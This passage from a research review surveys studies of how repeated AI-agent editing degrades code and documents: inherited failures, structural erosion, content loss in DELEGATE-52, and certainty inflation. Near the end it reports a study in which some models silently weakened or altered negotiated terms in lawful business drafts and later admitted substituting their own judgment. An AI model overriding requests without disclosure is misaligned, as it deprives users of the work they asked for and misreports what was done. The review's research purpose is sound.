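*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two causes in a different way. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The instructions, the model and the hidden tests are the same both times, so any difference in the results should come from the starting code or from chance.

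The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair start the first task from identical code, so that task shows how much scores can differ by chance. The runs that would later continue from the agent's own history did 1.8 points better on it.

On the later tasks, agents did 5.6 points worse when they started from their own code. The gap appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and it grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When success also required every earlier test to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. The table splits the pairs by the condition of the agent's starting code. Negative numbers mean agents did worse from their own code.

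| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Change in success on the new task | Change when earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already done | 619 | −1.1 points | +2.7 points |

The last row excludes cases in which the agent's earlier work had already completed the new task, and some cases that the authors could not check. On the remaining pairs, the agents did about equally well starting from either history.

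Part of the 14.0-point gap comes from how success is defined. An agent that starts with a failing test must repair it to count as successful, even though nobody has asked it to, while an agent that starts from the developers' code has no such failures to repair. Agents starting from code that failed earlier tests ended with all tests passing in only 1.9% of cases. The 7.6-point loss on the new task doesn't depend on this definition, so it is better evidence that inherited failures interfere with other work.

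Some of the inherited failures may be due more to the tests than to the code. In 26% of them, the tests relied on names or function arguments that the agent's code did not have, though a working program can use different names. When Pan and colleagues looked only at failures where the code ran but gave the wrong result, agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task. Another 28% of the inherited failures arose because the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so they reflect missing work rather than bad edits.

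In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeats its own earlier mistake. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to change a program that reads file changes so that it would also accept them as a string. Its code split the string into lines but lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept strings in a second place. The agent wrapped the string correctly and passed when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own version, it read its earlier code, copied the line-splitting and failed again. Sun and colleagues saw agents copy insecure code from the surrounding code in a similar way.

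In a second example, the task was to make a program that reads schedules work with Python 3. The developers defined two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code in the project relied on those names, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. The paper does not explain how that later code got into the agent's version, which under the study's rules should contain only the agent's changes. The situation is still realistic, because people and agents often edit the same file.

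### How much the two studies establish

Two research groups, using different models and study designs, agree that agents do worse on their own earlier work mainly because it contains uncaught mistakes. Neither group found that agents did much worse when working on agent-written code that passes its tests. Finding and repairing mistakes early should therefore prevent a good part of the harm, and the experiment with outside messages supports this.

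The evidence that verified agent code is just as good is less firm. Pan and colleagues say their data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but only on the measure that requires earlier tests to pass. On the new task alone, the margin of error allows a loss of up to 3.8 points. Cuadron and Gupta found small but statistically clear losses for three of the eleven models they tested this way. Small losses compound over a long chain of requests. Completing 94% of requests instead of 95% lowers the chance of getting through 20 without a failure from 36% to 29%.

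Both comparisons also include only agent code that passed the tests, which may be better than the agent's usual work in ways the tests do not measure. Neither study settles whether agent code is also harder for people to read or gradually becomes more tangled. The next section covers the code's structure.

Breaking existing behaviour was the most common cause of a first failure in the 20-request chains, but it affected only 3.3% of the FeatureArc runs that ended with a working feature. Much of this difference comes from length, as FeatureArc tasks average only 3.6 stages. At 2.5% per request, about 9% of tasks with 3.6 requests would have a regression. By a second FeatureArc measure, 7.3% of runs had every stage work at first but ended with a feature that did not. FeatureArc agents also keep the same conversation throughout, so they may remember why their earlier code is there.

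The share of starting points with an inherited failure also varies widely. It was 68% in SWE-Maintain after only one or two tasks, compared with 14% to 28% of requests in the 20-request chains. The SWE-Maintain agents were weaker at their tasks, solving about half or fewer even when they started from the developers' code. The 5.6-point gap is therefore an average for agents that fail often, and a more reliable agent would leave fewer failures to inherit. Three tasks are also too few to show whether the gap would keep growing.

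Both studies use only Python, and mostly small projects. The typical project had about 1,700 lines in SWE-Maintain and about 1,200 at the start of a 20-request chain. SWE-Milestone and FeatureArc cover other languages and also find that earlier failures make later work harder, so the pattern is probably not limited to Python. The break rates may differ in large projects, where an edit can affect code the agent has never read.

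The most important limit for safety is that "verified" means only that the code passed the hidden tests. If an agent deleted the username check from the first section's example, the code could still pass. The deletion would not make the next request harder either, because later features work just as well without the check. Unlike a fault that disrupts later work, a missing safeguard could therefore last through all 20 requests without causing a failure that someone might notice.

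## Does the structure of the code decay as agents extend it?

Code can pass every test and still become harder to change. A function that began with one job may take on five, or an agent may paste the same ten lines into several files instead of sharing them. Most of the studies below find that code becomes more tangled as agents add to it. There is much less evidence that tangled code makes the next request fail, and none of these studies tests whether it leads to security flaws.

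### Two measures of decay

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program for the first checkpoint and extends its own code at each later one. It keeps the files between checkpoints but not the conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on that design at later checkpoints.

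In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints require the tool to support JavaScript and C++, then to search for code with a particular structure, then to apply fixes automatically, then to support three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules directly into its search function has to keep reworking that function.

*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complex. It uses *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Each function f has a mass,

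mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and erosion is

(mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

Here is an invented program with three functions.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| check_name | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| save_name | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| main | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only main is above the cutoff, so erosion is 72/113, or 64%. Suppose a new feature needs three more decisions and 13 more lines. If the agent puts them into main, main's mass rises to 105 and erosion to 72%. If the agent writes a separate function of 16 lines instead, erosion falls to 56%.

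*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable the program uses only once.

### What happened over the checkpoints

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Larger programs naturally have more complex functions, but growth alone doesn't have to raise erosion, because erosion is measured as a share.

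In a problem called forge, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first, the function used a standard library to read command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options. Each option had two nearly identical blocks, one for a value after a space and one for a value after an equals sign. The agent never moved the shared logic into a separate function.

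Most of the rise in verbosity comes from this kind of copying. Duplication grew by 96% over the checkpoints, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

Newer models are not consistently better. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.7. These results predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the most reliable agents in the 20-request chains.

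Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will succeed. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, compared with −0.212 for the number of lines of code. The weak correlation with erosion fits the earlier finding that agents' verified code is nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to finish, but the number of lines predicted the next checkpoint's cost better than erosion did, with a correlation of 0.502 compared with 0.167.

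### Young agent projects and older human ones

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-led Python projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, sampling up to 30 saved changes from each project. The table groups some of these projects by their number of stars, which users award to projects they like.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code, all checkpoints | 68% | 44% |
| Human projects, all | 34% | 19% |
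| Human projects with under 100 stars | 33% | 21% |
| Human projects with at least 10,000 stars | 37% | 19% |
| Agent runs in which the measure rose | 77% | 75.5% |
| Human projects in which the measure rose | 53% | 68% |

The comparison may be unfair because the agents' programs are brand new, while many of the human projects are mature. Hobby projects with few stars score about the same as famous ones, which partly addresses this concern, but they can still be years old. A fairer test would measure human projects when they were as small as the agents' programs, and the paper doesn't do this.

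Because of the cutoff, a single edit can sharply change the erosion of a small program. If main in the invented program had a CC of 10, erosion would be zero, and one more decision would raise it to 62%. The same edit would barely change erosion in a program with hundreds of functions.

The paper's comparison of speeds has a similar weakness because it uses different units for agents and humans. Each checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while any amount of work can separate two sampled human changes. Erosion appears to grow five times faster for agents because it rose by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with 0.5 points per sampled human change. At these rates, however, erosion would grow by about 12 points over an average agent problem and about 15 points over a typical sampled human history.

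The shares in the last two rows of the table don't depend on the size of a step, and agents still do worse on them, clearly for erosion but only slightly for verbosity.

### Asking for cleaner code

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told agents to implement the specification, adding, "That is all you need to do." They then tried two other prompts with three models. The *anti-slop* prompt listed habits to avoid, including huge functions, heavy nesting and long chains of conditions. With the *plan-first* prompt, they asked the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then clean it up.

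| Model | Measure | Basic prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Erosion | 64% | 42% | 55% |
| | Checkpoints passing every test | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Erosion | 51% | 28% | 39% |
| | Checkpoints passing every test | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Erosion | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| | Checkpoints passing every test | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 averaged less erosion than the human projects. So some of the gap between agents and people comes from what the agents were asked to do.

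The prompts mostly lowered the starting level. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better structure than it began with. A lower start still helps, because at that rate code that starts 20 points lower would take about 15 checkpoints to reach the level where the other code began, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

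The cleaner code was also somewhat less correct. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 29 checkpoints with the basic prompt and at 18 with the anti-slop one. This may be because the anti-slop prompt also told agents to cut down on "extra defensive checks", some of which may have been needed, like the one in the username example. The paper doesn't report which tests the shorter programs failed, so this is a guess.

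### When repeated editing settles down

Other experiments show code becoming more stable over repeated edits. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, five times in a row. The files had 50 to 200 lines and came from a teaching collection that already follows good practice. Each request was independent, so the model saw only the latest version of the file.

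The share of lines that stayed the same was 45% in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. Most of the restructuring came early, when the model split long functions into shorter ones. The average file went from about three functions to six, the opposite of what happened to main in forge.

The model also removed comments. Files began with an average of 1.3 comments inside the code and ended with 0.2. A comment may be the only record of why a check exists, so losing it makes it easier for the model to delete the check in a later round.

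Peitek and colleagues made two more versions of each file, one with meaningless names and one with no comments. Their claim that all three converged on similar code is only partly true. The three pairs of versions ended about equally similar, but the versions did not become the same program. The similarity of changed lines between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, where 1 means identical.

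The wording of the request also mattered. When the prompt stressed good names, about 20% of lines in the original files still had a name changed in later rounds, and the model sometimes switched back and forth between names. Renaming can continue indefinitely because there is always another plausible name, whereas a file can run out of long functions to split.

This experiment therefore differs from SlopCodeBench largely in what the agents were asked to do. In both, agents edited their own output and began each round without memory of the last. But the Java files did the same job throughout, and every request was about their structure. In SlopCodeBench, each request added a new job and, under the basic prompt, included no instructions about structure. Code tends to change less and less over repeated edits when the request describes a state it can reach, while its structure tends to decay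 when each request adds features and the quickest place to put them is an existing function.

Cleaning up between features might combine the two, but neither study tested separate clean-up rounds. The closest test was the plan-first prompt, which told agents to clean up within each checkpoint, and it did not stop the rise.

Each clean-up can also break something. Peitek and colleagues ran existing tests on 154 of the files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Across all versions, 1.8% of test results were failures, including a few caused by the test setup. The failures usually involved edge cases such as empty input. Stable code can still lose properties, since the model changed about 8% of the lines even in the fifth round.

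### Projects that adopted coding agents

Real projects combine feature work, clean-up and human review, so they might avoid the decay seen in SlopCodeBench. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by their saved Cursor configuration files and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had none.

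The study compares how much each group changed over the same months. If complexity grew by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 20% in similar projects that did not, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a 25% increase (1.50/1.20). This comparison controls for fixed differences between projects and for trends that affect all of them, but not for other changes that coincided with adopting Cursor, such as the arrival of a new team.

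The follow-up study *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* applied the same method to agents that work more independently. It separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from those that had not. The table shows the estimated effects from both studies. Complexity is totaled across the whole project, with extra weight for nested code, and the warnings come from static analysis.

| Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
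|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Adopted agents, no earlier AI editor | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% |
| Adopted agents after an AI editor | −6.3% (not significant) | +19.0% (not significant) | +42.9% |

The Cursor paper's discussion section gives the increase in complexity as 25%, but 41.6% is the figure that follows from its results.

More code usually means more total complexity, so part of these increases may reflect growth in the codebase. In a second analysis, of month-to-month changes, He and colleagues found that codebase size explained most of the variation in warnings and complexity. With size held constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%.

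In the last row of the table, complexity rose even though output did not, which also suggests that growth isn't the whole explanation. But that group is small, with 117 projects and 73 matched controls according to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which reuses the data. Based on the error that *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports, the true increase in complexity could be from about 14% to 79%.

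Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the extra complexity remained. Complexity seems to slow later work, but He and colleagues estimate that it would have to roughly triple to cancel out the gain. They suspect that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using the tool.

The decay does not clearly extend to how the larger parts of a program fit together. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that did not, for up to six months after adoption. The study counted *architectural smells*, such as two packages of code that each depend on the other. The number of smells barely changed (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%.

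Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but only because the amount of code grew. Code size may have distorted the Windows churn figures in a similar way. Smell density was still falling at six months, so the study is too short to show whether smells eventually catch up with the growth in code.

### How long agent-written lines last

If agents' code were poor, developers might soon replace it. The software company GitClear reported that the share of lines revised within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread, but it compared different years and didn't separate AI-written lines from human ones. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the idea directly in *Will It Survive?* by following 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted contributions to 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025.

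A *hazard ratio* compares how likely agent lines and human lines are to be changed at any given moment, and a ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer. When every contribution counted equally, the ratio was 0.83. It was 0.76 for agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot and Codex, and 0.95, close to no difference, for Devin, which works more independently. When every line counted equally, a few huge contributions dominated the result, and the overall difference was no longer significant.

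Other researchers have reported that agent code lasts less time than human code, or about as long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran their analysis in 88 ways to see how much the method matters. For supervised agents, the direction of the result almost never changed. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's lines were changed sooner. Only three did when the analysis accounted for one edit often changing many lines in the same project.

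Survival is a weak measure of quality, since a line may last because it is right or because nobody wants to touch the function it is in. It helps to know why lines were changed, which Xia and Miller (2026) studied across 182 projects over 13 months in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*. Developers and agents changed agent-written code about as often as human code overall, but the rate of corrections, mainly bug fixes, was 46% higher for agent-written code. Reverts, which undo a change completely, were not significantly more common.

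Problems also seemed to accumulate, since projects needed more corrections in the month after agents had written a larger share of their code. The extra maintenance that agent code needed was about 6% greater for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review.

The 46% figure depends on how researchers decide which changes are corrections. Xia and Miller relied mostly on keywords and file types, and used a language model for unclear cases. One author's labels for 100 changes agreed closely with these classifications. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result changed with the classification method. In their tests, keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other.

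### Thirty-five versions of one agent's software

The *harness*, the program that connects a model to its tools, also changes constantly. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on the same 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they processed nearly twice as much text.

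The study shows how a heavily edited program can lose a property that nobody tests. In every example where Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced worse performance to a particular change, that change had passed the project's automated checks. The study is not direct evidence of structural decay, because it doesn't measure the structure of the harness's code or how much of it agents wrote. Because changes to the harness can affect performance, anyone testing a long chain of edits should keep the harness version fixed, along with the model.

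### From tangled code to security flaws

Shukla and colleagues found a correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle whether one causes the other. SlopCodeBench does not test security. The warnings in the Cursor study came from SonarQube, which mixes security problems with other kinds. Xia and Miller found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses than human ones, but those weaknesses were already there when projects accepted the code, so later decay did not cause them.

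Decay could plausibly cause flaws. One of the seven options in the forge program sets the user's role, and two blocks of code read it. If an agent is later asked to make role checks stricter and updates only one block, a user could avoid the stricter check by typing an equals sign instead of a space. Deng and colleagues traced some vulnerabilities in AI-built applications to incomplete changes of this kind, but did not report whether duplicated code caused them.

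Researchers could test this by writing two versions of a program that behave identically, one tidy and one tangled, and having agents make the same changes to both. Comparing how many protections each version loses would separate the effect of structure from the effects of size and age.

Until then, measures of structure are a poor substitute for checking the protections themselves. Orlanski and colleagues cite research by Cotroneo and colleagues in which total complexity could fall while vulnerabilities rose. Erosion can rise or fall when a safeguard is removed. Deleting check_name from the invented program would raise erosion from 64% to 74%, because a smaller share of the remaining code would be simple. If the same check had been two decisions inside main, deleting it would bring main down to the cutoff, and erosion would fall to zero.

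## Do other documents lose content under repeated AI editing?

Contracts and accounts have nothing like the tests a researcher can run on a program after each edit to see what broke, and people rarely reread a whole document after asking for one change. The main evidence on repeated document editing comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026. Three leading models of the time lost an average of about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. The benchmark measures how much of the original content survives, not safety or user satisfaction.

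### An edit and its inverse

Scoring an ordinary edit requires a correct answer to compare it with, and writing one for every step of a long chain takes a lot of expert time. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by asking a model for an edit and then its inverse, which together make a *round trip*. A perfect model would return the document to its original state, so the original serves as the correct answer.

Accounting ledgers are one of the benchmark's 52 kinds of document. Suppose a ledger has 200 entries. The first request is to split it into one file per expense category, and the second is to merge the files again. Splitting would lose the original order of the entries, so the first request also includes saving that order in a separate file. If the model leaves two entries out of the travel file, the merge can't restore them, and the rebuilt ledger has 198 entries. A program written for ledgers then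 scores how closely the rebuilt entries match the originals, from 0 to 100%, ignoring harmless formatting differences.

A document can score high even when a strict property no longer holds. If one of the 200 amounts is wrong, the score may be about 99.5%, but "all amounts are correct" is false.

The next round trip starts from the rebuilt ledger and usually makes a different pair of edits. Ten round trips make 20 edit rounds, which the researchers call interactions. Each request opens a new session where the model sees only the current files, so agent drift can't explain the losses. The benchmark has 310 sets of files, each with five to ten pairs of edits. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

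### Nineteen models after 20 edits

The table shows six of the 19 models. A large failure is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. The last column, calculated from the study's averages, shows how many points runs with large failures lost to them.

| Model | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure | Points lost to large failures in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38% | 50 |
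| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 55% | 48 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 61% | 54 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 69% | 55 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 80% | 63 |
| GPT 4o | 14.7% | 96% | 93 |

The version of GPT 4o in the test is only 16 months older than GPT 5.4, so models were improving quickly.

Python programs are the main exception, and most models lost almost nothing from them. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up post from May 2026, reports an average loss of under 1% for Python, compared with 19% to 34% for strong models across all kinds of document. Models generally did best on repetitive files full of symbols and numbers, and worst on ordinary prose. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files and 89.9% on everyday documents such as calendars. Models may do better on code because developers can train them on it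 and check the results automatically.

The Python result doesn't conflict with the regressions in Cuadron and Gupta's 20-request chains. Their agents had to add new behaviour that worked with the old, whereas here a model only has to rearrange a program and then undo the change.

### Half the documents lose half their content

Large failures account for 81% of the points that GPT 5.4 lost, and for an even larger share with some other models. The average score of 71.5% therefore describes a typical document poorly. In 45% of GPT 5.4's runs, no round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more, while in the other 55%, documents lost about half their content to large failures.

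Among the stronger models, the better ones have large failures less often, but those failures do about as much damage. A single mistake can cause a large failure. For example, if a model leaves one category file out of a merge, a fifth of the ledger may disappear.

A good first result is weak evidence that later ones will be good. Of the GPT 5.4 runs that had a large failure, only a quarter had one in the first round trip. A user who checked only that first pair of edits would miss the first large failure in the other three-quarters.

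GPT 5.4's drops added up to 32.7 points per run, but its final score was only 28.5 points below perfect, so later round trips must have recovered about four points. The repair rate r is evidently low when nobody points out what is missing.

### Why the losses slow down

GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the content after ten round trips. It would have kept 56% if it had lost the same share of the remaining content on every trip.

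| Round trips | Constant rate of loss | GPT 5.4, varied edits | GPT 5.4, one pair of edits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 79.4% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 71.5% | 87.1% |

Repetition explains part of the difference. Each set of files has only five to ten pairs of edits, so many later round trips repeat earlier ones. The last column comes from a smaller test in which the model repeated a single pair. On the same documents, varied edits left 66.9%. A given edit may tend to destroy the same kind of detail each time, and once a model has dropped the cents from every amount, repeating the edit can't remove them again.

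But the losses slow down before any edits repeat. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the remaining content on the first round trip and 4.0% on the fourth. The documents that a model handles badly probably fail early and leave the sturdier ones, as with the fragile properties in the first section. Among runs that had not yet had a large failure, 14% had one on the first round trip and about 4% on the tenth, though repetition probably also contributes to that drop.

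In a longer test, GPT 5.4 kept 72.9% after 20 edits and 58.7% after 100, and the researchers saw no sign of the decline levelling off. Most of the 50 round trips repeated earlier edits, so a user who kept making new kinds of request would probably lose more.

### Missing content and wrong content

The researchers also estimated how much of the loss was deletion and how much was *corruption*, meaning content that is present but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 75%, they count 10 points as deletion and 15 as corruption. By this method, deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

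The better models' errors may therefore be harder to notice. A wrong date doesn't shorten a document the way a missing section does.

Counting entries can mislabel errors, however. If a model deletes a real entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the loss counts as corruption. In a second analysis, which labelled failures by type, deletion made up 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT 4o's. This difference is in the same direction as the one from counting entries, but much smaller.

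Models don't reliably find the damage when they compare the two versions. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well rebuilt documents matched the originals. For pairs of similar length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's scores. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Some of the disagreement could come from faults in the benchmark's scoring programs, which the researchers treated as correct in this comparison.

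### Longer documents and unneeded files

Longer documents lost a larger share of their content. In a test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in versions of about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 59.9% in versions of about 10,000. After the first round trip, the gap was seven percentage points.

The researchers conclude that length and repetition multiply each other's effects. Ordinary compounding is enough to explain the wider gap. If every round trip lost content at the same rate as the first, 76% of the content would remain in the short versions and 35% in the long ones.

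These edits reorganise the whole document, whatever its length, so the possible extra risk to short files inferred from relative churn does not apply here.

The main experiment also gave the models one to five unneeded files on related topics. Without those files, GPT 5.4 kept 77.8% after 20 edits instead of 71.5%. The difference after one round trip was 0.4 points, so a short test would have missed nearly all of the effect.

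### Would better editing tools help?

In the main experiment, models wrote out the edited files in full. The researchers also tried a basic harness that let four models read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with it. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

In the thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the developer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding tools let a model replace one passage and leave the rest alone. Willison acknowledged that models could have used Python to do the same.

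GPT 5.4 edited only with code in 45% of cases and only by writing out files in 49%, but its overall score was lower than without tools. Editing with code can also cause damage. Another commenter on Hacker News described asking a model to update the comment at the top of each source file. The model wrote a program to do this, and the program also changed every line ending.

Replacing single passages would probably help most with small corrections, but many of DELEGATE-52's edits are larger, such as splitting a ledger into category files, which a model can't do by changing one line. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about large reorganisations than about a product that fixes a sentence at a time. The benefit isn't certain even for small changes, since Rawal and colleagues got worse programs when models sent only the changed lines.

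Microsoft also warns against treating the harness as typical of commercial products, which can use extra checks and specialised tools to reduce the losses. That is plausible, but the post includes no measurements of how much content such products lose.

### Do reversible edits resemble real work?

Few people ask a model to split a ledger, merge it again and then do something similar nine more times. A round trip can also fail because the model doesn't undo an edit correctly, a mistake that a real user might never encounter. The score doesn't separate errors made in the forward edit from errors made in undoing it. If half the loss came from the undo requests, the forward edits alone would lose content about half as fast as the results suggest.

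The type of edit also matters slightly. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting and merging scored lower and those that involved changing short strings of text scored higher, but the correlations were no stronger than 0.08. Average scores were lower for tasks that combined operations, falling from 94.0% with one operation to 82.6% with five.

Other features of the test make the models look better than they are. A model that does only part of an edit has less to undo, so it can get a high score for incomplete work. GPT 5.4 judged 12,409 individual steps and classed 16.7% as only partly carried out. A model that returned the document untouched would score 100%, but models rarely did this.

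The study also didn't test human editors. Some commenters argued that a person who had to reproduce a whole document while editing it would do worse than an AI. That may be true, but people normally edit a document in place.

### What newer models do

The newest model in the study dates from March 2026. There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do better if the earlier trend continued.

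Other recent benchmarks test related skills. *DocOps* (2026) gives agents 210 tasks on documents in their original file formats. Agents performed substantially worse on tasks that required tracking more steps or preserving more of a document's structure. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) checks whether edits to office files leave the rest of the file intact, but leaves chains of edits to future work.

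The latest models can also change a document on purpose. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, in about three-quarters of cases the model admitted substituting its own judgment.

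These were single drafts, so the results don't show how often a model would change an agreed term while editing something else. Claude Opus 5.5 made the most unannounced changes here, although it had the fewest failures in the 20-request coding chains, so a model can be reliable in one sense and not in the other. Better accuracy would not remove changes that a model makes because it disagrees with the request.

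### "Possibly" becomes "is"

A rewrite can keep every fact in a sentence and still change how certain it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed. A small model, Qwen3 (8B), presented the disease as the cause.

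Most of the models made claims sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain, so later changes are unlikely to cancel earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had the same 20% chance of making a sentence sound more certain and nothing reversed the change, the share after five would be 67%, so here too the damage grows more slowly than it would at a constant rate. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

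Certainty is hard to measure, and the human raters often disagreed with one another. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge because it matched the average human rating better than individual raters typically did. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced exaggeration but did not eliminate it. People exaggerate too, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that media coverage inflates about 30% of scientific findings.

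### A hundred translations

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a text can move when each step starts from the previous step's output. In the experiment, two small models from 2023 and 2024 translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Current models would probably do much better, so the experiment is more useful for showing how errors build on one another than for estimating their rate.

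One example started with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, there had been an explosion and the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. By the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car. Each version is a fairly ordinary sentence, so a reader without the original would have little reason to suspect the later ones.

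News articles lost facts about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Alternating between the two models was no better than using either model alone with French, and with Thai it was better than one model but worse than the other.

Newer studies find that repeatedly rewritten text often stabilizes. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that the amount of change fell sharply from round to round as a model refined its own text, much as it did when GPT-5.1 repeatedly tidied Java files. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some texts end up cycling through the same versions while others keep changing. As with code, a text that stabilizes may already have lost something, such as a hedge.

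### Images lose more, by a harsher test

The DELEGATE-52 researchers also tested nine image models on six photographs. None scored above 65% after the first round trip, and the best scored about 30% after 20 edits. These scores are not comparable with those for text. One edit redraws a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and another replaces chicken with salmon. The model then has to restore the original from the edited picture alone, but even a perfect editor couldn't know exactly what the chicken looked like. The score also compares colours and individual pixels, so a convincing photograph of a different piece of chicken would lose points.

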